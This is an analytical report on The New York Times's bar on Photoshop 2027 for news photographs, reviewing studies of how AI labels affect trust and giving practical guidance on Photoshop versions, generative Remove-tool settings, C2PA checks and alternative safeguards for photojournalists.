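*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) measured people's brain activity and eye movements in an experiment with images of faces. Its main result, stated in the title, supports the general idea that information about AI use can affect how people judge a picture. But a face without a news story is quite different from a photograph of a march, where the reader also has a caption, a byline and the newspaper's name.

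*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) has the strongest design of the studies on news. It used a probability sample of UK adults, which represents the population better than the volunteers in most online studies. Half of the participants read a text labelled as AI-generated, and the other half read it without a label. Those who saw the label considered the text less accurate, but the label's other effects were limited. This is reasonable evidence that labels lower belief in an article, though people may react differently to a photograph.

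An earlier study by Altay and Gilardi (2024) helps explain the reaction. They showed labelled headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and the UK. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" reduced belief in it, even when it was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as labelling a headline false. Participants tended to assume that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision.

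If readers make the same assumption about photographs, they will think an AI label on a repaired picture means that a model produced the whole scene. The word "modified" might prevent this. None of these experiments compared "AI-generated" with "AI-edited" on a news photograph, so the size of any benefit is unknown. But the wording could well matter. The face study cites work by Gamage and colleagues showing that a label's wording, placement and appearance change what people think it means.

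Not every experiment has found an effect. The UK paper cites two studies in which an AI label made no significant difference, one to a text's credibility and the other to judgements of quality. Differences between groups of volunteers may explain some of the disagreement.

A label's effect can also depend on the items around it. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which the face study also reviews, participants read the same human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing the profiles to AI reduced trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. An Instagram feed is such a mix, but a newspaper's website normally isn't, so the same label might have a different effect there.

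### Would one label cost a newspaper its readers' trust?

The experiments support a narrower claim, that people who notice a label on a picture will probably believe that picture a little less. They measured reactions to particular items soon after people saw them. To test the larger claim, researchers would need to put an AI label on a real photograph from a named newspaper, then ask people how much they trust the newspaper, and ideally ask again some weeks later. They would also need to measure how much a correction or explanation helps.

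One label seems unlikely to cause a general loss of trust. Many readers would never see it, because they read the paper on its own site or use a platform that does not display the record. Some who saw it would ignore it. For trust to fall, the rest would have to blame the newspaper as well as doubt the picture. The UK experiment found limited wider effects, which is a reason to doubt that many would, although it tested a text rather than a picture.

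Critics may be a bigger risk than ordinary readers. People on X accused the Times over its Tehran photograph without needing an AI label. If a file contains an AI record, anyone who obtains the file can check it with Adobe's Inspect tool and publish the result, so a few people could show the record to an audience that would never have looked for it.

The Times's rule is so strict that a genuine record of a dust repair would prove a breach. The paper could explain that the edit was harmless, but it would also have to admit that its rule had failed. A publication that openly allowed generative dust removal would have less to explain.

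### The case for visible labels

Some AI labels on photographs are correct. If someone uses a generative tool to remove a bystander from the street march, the label gives readers information they cannot get from the picture. A newspaper that forbids such edits should want that information too. Reinisch (2026), a policy executive at Meta, argues in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that people need more help identifying AI media as it becomes more photorealistic. That argument does not depend on trusting the company.

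Hiding every "edited" label in a menu protects honest photographers, but it also protects deceivers, such as someone who adds a weapon to a photograph of a real event. Such a picture may be more convincing than an invented scene, because the street, the weather and most of the people in it are real.

The Oversight Board (2026) wants Meta to do more labelling. It was concerned by reports that Meta was properly labelling only some of the output from its own AI tools. It also found that user disclosure and referral to Meta's policy team could not keep up with the volume of AI video.

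The Fstoppers article *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* makes the good objection that honest people leave the metadata in their files while deceivers remove it. The system therefore flags a photographer who repaired a dust spot and misses a deliberate fake. Mosseri acknowledged part of this problem in 2024 when he said that some AI content would go unmarked because its makers tried to avoid the label.

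Missing labels can also do harm. Research on credibility warnings has found that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more believable, even after the researchers explain the labelling policy. If AI labels work the same way, an unlabelled fake could seem more believable because other images are labelled. Weaker labels on edited photographs would not solve that problem.

Platforms could make the labels more accurate by telling readers in plain words whether AI generated an image or only modified it, a distinction Adobe's record can already show. But "Part of this photograph was changed with AI" would be true of both the dust repair and the removal of the bystander. To show readers which edit had happened, the platform would also need to know where in the image it was made.

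## Does avoiding one version of Photoshop solve the problem?

Avoiding Photoshop 2027 solves only part of the problem. It keeps contributing photographers away from Adobe's newest generative tools, but Photoshop 2026, which the Times still allows, also has generative tools and can write AI records. To be fairly sure of filing a picture without generated content, a photographer still has to change a setting in the Remove tool and inspect the exported file. The rule's main advantage is that anyone can check a version number in a few seconds. The rule will become harder to follow after about November 2027, when Adobe will probably stop fixing security faults in Photoshop 2026.

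### Getting the right version and settings

A photographer who has not updated yet needs to stop the installer from deleting Photoshop 2026. Adobe's *Install older versions of Creative Cloud apps* explains how. The photographer turns on Auto-update in the preferences of the Creative Cloud desktop app, opens the advanced options for Photoshop and deselects "Remove older versions". However, automatic updates will presumably install the release that the Times has barred, and a picture could then open in Photoshop 2027 by mistake. The option doesn't appear for people whose school or employer has disabled automatic updates.

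Anyone who has already lost Photoshop 2026 can reinstall it from the same app:

1. Under Apps, select Your apps.
2. On the Photoshop tile, select the More actions icon and then Other versions.
3. Find version 27.11.1, or the highest number beginning with 27, and select Install.

Adobe suggests uninstalling the newer version before reinstalling the older one, so that preferences carry over. A photographer who needs Photoshop 2027 for other clients can keep it installed, but should then check the settings in the older version.

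The most important setting is the Remove tool's mode. *Adobe releases Photoshop 27.7* (Thacker, 2026) notes that users can choose whether the tool uses generative AI. The photographer should select "Generative AI off", because Auto leaves the choice to the software. According to Adobe, anyone who has downloaded the generative model to their computer can delete it at any time. The tool then can't generate anything while the computer is offline.

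Photographers can also use the preferences to hide the switch for the AI Assisted Editor. Brinsa points out that this tidies the screen but doesn't change how any tool in the ordinary workspace works.

### One assignment from import to filing

Suppose a contributing photographer covers an afternoon street march and has to file by six. They copy the camera files to a laptop and choose a picture with a speck of sensor dust in the sky.

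They open the picture in Camera Raw, crop it and lighten it slightly. They repair the speck with the Heal tool and leave the generative AI checkbox empty. Then they open the picture in Photoshop and look at the version number. If it begins with 28, they close the picture and open it in Photoshop 2026 instead.

After final toning, they export a JPEG. If Photoshop shows a message about AI or Content Credentials during the export, they should stop and find out why.

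Next they drag the JPEG into Adobe's Inspect tool, which displays any C2PA data in the file, and look for an entry showing that generative AI created or modified the picture. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* offers a similar checker that runs in the browser. That should keep the picture on the photographer's computer, which could matter if it is sensitive and unpublished.

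Posting a test copy on a social network is a poor substitute for inspecting the file. When Brinsa posted a Photoshop export containing an AI record to LinkedIn, the Content Credentials icon appeared while he was preparing the post but was missing from the published version.

If the file has no AI record, the photographer can send it. If it has one, the safest course is to redo the edits from the camera file without the tool they suspect. Deleting the record would leave any generated pixels in the picture. If the record reappears even though they used no generative tool, they should tell the photo department and list the steps they took.

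Checking 40 pictures at 30 seconds each would take 20 minutes, which is a lot before a six o'clock deadline. A photographer in a hurry could reasonably check the pictures with repairs first.

### How long Photoshop 2026 will remain usable

Photoshop 2026 should remain available, with security fixes, for about another year. Under Adobe's *Creative Cloud Support Policy*, it is now the "previous version". People on individual plans can normally get customer service help for a previous version, but not bug fixes or security updates.

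Adobe also designates one version of some programs for long-term support, and that version keeps getting security fixes for up to a year. Adobe mostly reserves these versions for large organizations, but freelancers can use Photoshop's too. The policy page lists an old version of Photoshop, but Adobe's November release notes give the current one as 27.11.1. Adobe usually names a replacement each November and then stops issuing security fixes for the old version.

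The Photoshop 2026 download will probably disappear at about the same time. In a list last updated in March 2026, Adobe offers the current release and the one before it. When Photoshop 2028 comes out, presumably in November 2027, Photoshop 2026 will be two releases behind.

The illustrator Paladini ran into this limit in August (*Download Photoshop 2024*, 2026). Creative Cloud offered nothing older than Photoshop 2025, and customer support said company policy allowed nothing older. On Paladini's second attempt, a consultant provided two earlier versions, but by then Paladini had lost two hours of work. A photographer who wants Photoshop 2026 after next November would do better to install it before then, since Adobe says it doesn't automatically remove unsupported programs.

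If the Times still bars Photoshop 2027 and its successors when earlier versions stop getting security fixes, contributing photographers will have to use unpatched software or switch to another editor. The rule therefore makes sense as a pause while the paper tests the new release, but not as a permanent policy.

### The case for a version rule

The best argument for the rule is that a contributor can check a version number "in five seconds, on deadline", as Brinsa puts it, without understanding how any tool works. A rule against generative tools depends on the photographer's ability to recognize them.

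A picture editor can often check the version too, because editing programs usually write their name and version number into a file's ordinary metadata. Finding out how a freelancer set the Remove tool is much harder.

Barring the whole release also meant that Looram and Haner did not have to identify every risky function. Testing each tool would have taken longer, and they might have missed one. Adobe released Photoshop 2027 on 10 November, so they had at most two weeks to examine it before the email became public, and Adobe has published no list of the tools that trigger an AI record.

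But Brinsa's main example is weak support for barring this particular release. He uses the Remove tool's Auto mode to show that photographers can't always recognize generative AI, but the version the Times allows has that mode too.

The rule therefore helps only with what changed in version 28.0. Photographers are unlikely to use most of the new tools by accident. The exceptions are the upgraded Remove tool, which may take out a shadow the photographer did not mark, and perhaps Relight. Avoiding these two tools is worthwhile, but it does not solve the older problem.

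### Objections to the rule

The permitted version can also add an AI record to a photograph, as seems to have happened with the client work that Instagram labelled. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* therefore warns that going back a version does not guarantee a file without one.

The Times forbids generative AI on news photographs in every version of Photoshop, but photographers may break this ban without noticing, which is why the paper sent the email. Adding a sentence that tells them to turn off generative AI in the Remove tool would prevent much of this accidental use.

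The rule names only Photoshop, so a photographer could obey it and still edit the whole picture in Lightroom with Generative Remove, which also adds an AI record. Camera Raw has a generative option too. But a photographer is less likely to use either one by accident than to get a generative repair from Photoshop's Auto mode, because the Lightroom tool has "generative" in its name and Camera Raw's option has its own checkbox. The rule also doesn't cover other companies' editors, some of which enlarge or clean up pictures with generative models.

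One could also argue that photographers who obey the picture rules would rarely open a generative tool, because cropping and adjusting tone don't require one. The main exception is dust removal, which is common.

According to Barlark, the website DIY Photography verified that basic blemish retouching in Photoshop 2027 adds an AI tag. This is weak evidence, because Barlark's article is AI-written and does not identify the tool or its settings. The result would be unsurprising if the tester used the Remove tool with generative AI on, but much more worrying if they used an ordinary healing tool.

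Even a small risk matters to a newspaper that publishes many pictures, because a critic needs only one altered photograph to use against it. If its freelancers file 20,000 photographs a year and one in 1,000 contains a generative repair that nobody noticed, the paper receives 20 such photographs a year.

The last objection is that photographers on an old version miss later improvements. Version 28.0 fixed two faults involving Denoise. Photoshop 27.10 did not load pictures edited with Denoise when photographers sent them from Lightroom, and Photoshop on a Mac could not open raw files after a Denoise adjustment in Camera Raw. Photographers who work in poor light may well use Denoise, and the release notes don't make clear whether 27.11.1 has the same fixes. Photographers on an old version also miss Quick Compare, which could help them spot an unwanted change.

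Security is less of a problem if photographers install the right version. In a bulletin of 8 September, Adobe (2026) listed eight critical flaws in Photoshop 27.6 and earlier, most of which could let an attacker run code on the victim's computer. Version 27.7 fixed them, and Adobe knew of no attacks that had used them. Photographers who went back to 27.6 because it was the last version before Adobe added the on-device generative model would be exposed to all eight flaws again. Version 27.11.1 doesn't have these flaws and should receive security fixes for the next year.

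Ordinary bugs are harder to deal with, because Adobe's policy promises bug fixes only for the latest release. Some users have reported AI notices in Photoshop 2026 that they cannot explain. If a bug is causing them, Adobe might fix it only in Photoshop 2027, which contributing photographers can't use for the Times.

### Does the bar conflict with the Times's support for photo records?

The Times helped found the Content Authenticity Initiative with Adobe and Twitter, and reportedly still supports records of a picture's history. Its 2021 prototype for tracing a news photograph included Photoshop as a step, so it relied on the same kind of editing record that now worries the photo department.

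Brinsa sees an irony here but no contradiction, since in his view the Times fears only a wrong record. That explanation works well if Photoshop records a generative repair that the photographer later deleted, because a reader could easily misunderstand the finished picture. It works less well if a photographer unknowingly removes dust with a generative model, because a record of modified content is then accurate. The Times would be avoiding a true record, partly because readers might think the scene was invented and partly because the record would show that someone had broken the newspaper's rule.

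The Times can maintain the bar and still support these records. It told photographers to avoid certain software but did not tell them to strip metadata from their files. A newspaper can want an accurate history of every picture and also want no generative edits in that history.

If photographers began deleting all C2PA data to be safe, they would also delete the camera's signed record, if there was one, and any history of legitimate edits. The Times could discourage this by asking contributors to keep the data and to turn on Photoshop's optional editing history. A file whose history showed only a crop and a change of exposure would be useful evidence for the paper and close to what the 2021 prototype was designed to provide.

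### How the alternatives compare

The Times or Adobe could deal with the problem in several other ways. The table compares these options in two cases from the street march. In one, a photographer removes dust from the sky without knowing that the tool is generative. In the other, a photographer deliberately removes a bystander.

| Approach | Unnoticed generative dust repair | Deliberate removal of a bystander |
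|---|---|---|
| Bar on Photoshop 2027 | Prevents it only if the repair depends on something new in that release | Does not prevent it |
| Switch for all generative functions | Prevents it if the switch covers the tool | Does not prevent it, since the photographer can turn the switch off or use the cloning tool |
| List of permitted tools | Prevents it if the list also specifies settings | Does not prevent it |
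| Raw file sent with the edited picture | An editor would probably miss it | An editor who compares the two would probably find it |
| Camera that signs its pictures | Does not prevent it | Helps if the editor can see the signed original |

Rules about software mainly help honest photographers avoid altering a scene by accident. An editor who has the original file can look for changes to the scene, whatever tool the photographer used. A newspaper worried about both accidents and deception would need both software rules and access to original files.

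### A switch for generative tools

A switch that disables every generative function would be the most convenient solution for photographers. Foley and Digital Camera World have both called for one.

The photojournalist Palmer (2025) made a similar request 19 months before the Times's email became public. Palmer wrote to Adobe executives asking for a "Photoshop Neutral", a version of the company's photo editors without generative AI. It would limit news photographers to tools that resemble darkroom techniques, and schools could use it to teach photojournalism. Palmer accepted that using the generative tools was still optional but wondered "for how long?" The Times's warning suggests this concern was reasonable.

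A separate edition would be easier to check than a switch, because an editor could probably identify it from the file's metadata, just as they can identify a version number. With a switch, the editor would have to trust the photographer unless Photoshop recorded the setting in the file. In either case, Adobe would need to decide whether borderline tools, such as Enhance Edge, count as generative.

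Both would let photographers install every update. The Times could then drop its bar on Photoshop 2027, and nobody would have to depend on a version that stops getting security fixes in a year.

The new transparency laws require a record of generative edits, but they do not require Adobe to keep generative tools switched on. If no generative tool can run, Photoshop has no new generative edits to record, though a picture could still carry an older record from another program.

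Adobe does not appear to have said publicly whether it will add such a switch. Its labeling FAQ does not discuss disabling the tools, and Palmer does not mention a reply from the executives. The company already provides an off setting for the Remove tool, so it evidently does not object to such settings for single functions. It may be less willing to add a switch that hides all the generative features it promotes, though that is a guess about its commercial interests.

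### A list of permitted tools

The Times could publish a list of permitted tools without waiting for Adobe. Photographers now know only which release to avoid, and a list would show them what they can use. It might include cropping, exposure adjustments, Heal, Clone and the Remove tool with generative AI off, and it could also cover Lightroom and Camera Raw.

A tool can change while keeping its name. The Remove tool has changed twice since October 2024, and a list written before either change would have become misleading unless someone revised it. The photo department would have to test the tools after each update and tell its freelancers about any changes.

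A list of safe settings would therefore work best alongside a version rule. The Times could approve one version, test the common tools in it, and write the list for that version. It would need to repeat the work only when it approved another version.

### Raw files and cameras that sign pictures

A raw file contains the camera's sensor data before most of the processing that produces a finished picture. An editor who receives one can compare it with the edited JPEG, as World Press Photo's analysts do with contest entries. If a generative model had opened the eyes of someone who was blinking, the comparison would show it even if the JPEG had no record of AI use.

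Sending raw files is slow, however, because they are often several times the size of a JPEG, and a photographer at a crowded march may have only a weak phone connection. Editors would also need time to compare the files, and some photographers on tight deadlines shoot only JPEGs. It would be more practical to ask photographers to keep their camera files and send them on request, for example when a picture arrives with an unexpected AI record.

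A raw file would not stop a platform from labelling the edited picture, because the record would still be in the JPEG, but it would help the Times defend the picture. When people accused the paper of manipulating its photograph of a crowd in Tehran, an original camera file would have been much stronger evidence than a statement about the paper's rules.

Some cameras can sign a picture when the photographer takes it, much as Photoshop signs its records. This signature makes it harder to pass off an altered file as the original.

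Even a crop changes the signed data, so the editing program has to write a new record that refers to the signed original. If the photographer uses a generative tool at that stage, Photoshop still adds an AI record. Camera signing can show which photo an edit started from, but it can't prevent the accident that worries the Times.

Cost is another obstacle. Palmer wrote in April 2025 that only very expensive cameras could create these credentials, and that the credentials were of limited value to most people. More cameras may offer them now, but freelancers often buy their own equipment. Requiring a signing camera for every assignment would exclude some good photographers, and storing the raw file can provide part of the same benefit.

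### What other publishers have told photographers

The Times is the only named publisher known to have told photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027. According to Barlark, some Threads commenters said that other publishers and editors had warned them about it too. Their claims are unconfirmed but plausible, because the Times's own instruction became public only after someone posted it, and similar emails from other publishers could have stayed private.

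No major agency is known to have issued a rule about Photoshop 2027. The AP updated its AI standards in October, the month before the release, so that update was probably not a response to it.

A freelancer with several clients may therefore face different instructions for the same software, some of them unpublished. Until the clients explain their rules, the simplest precaution is to use Photoshop 27.11.1 for all news work, with the Remove tool's generative AI turned off, and to keep the camera files.
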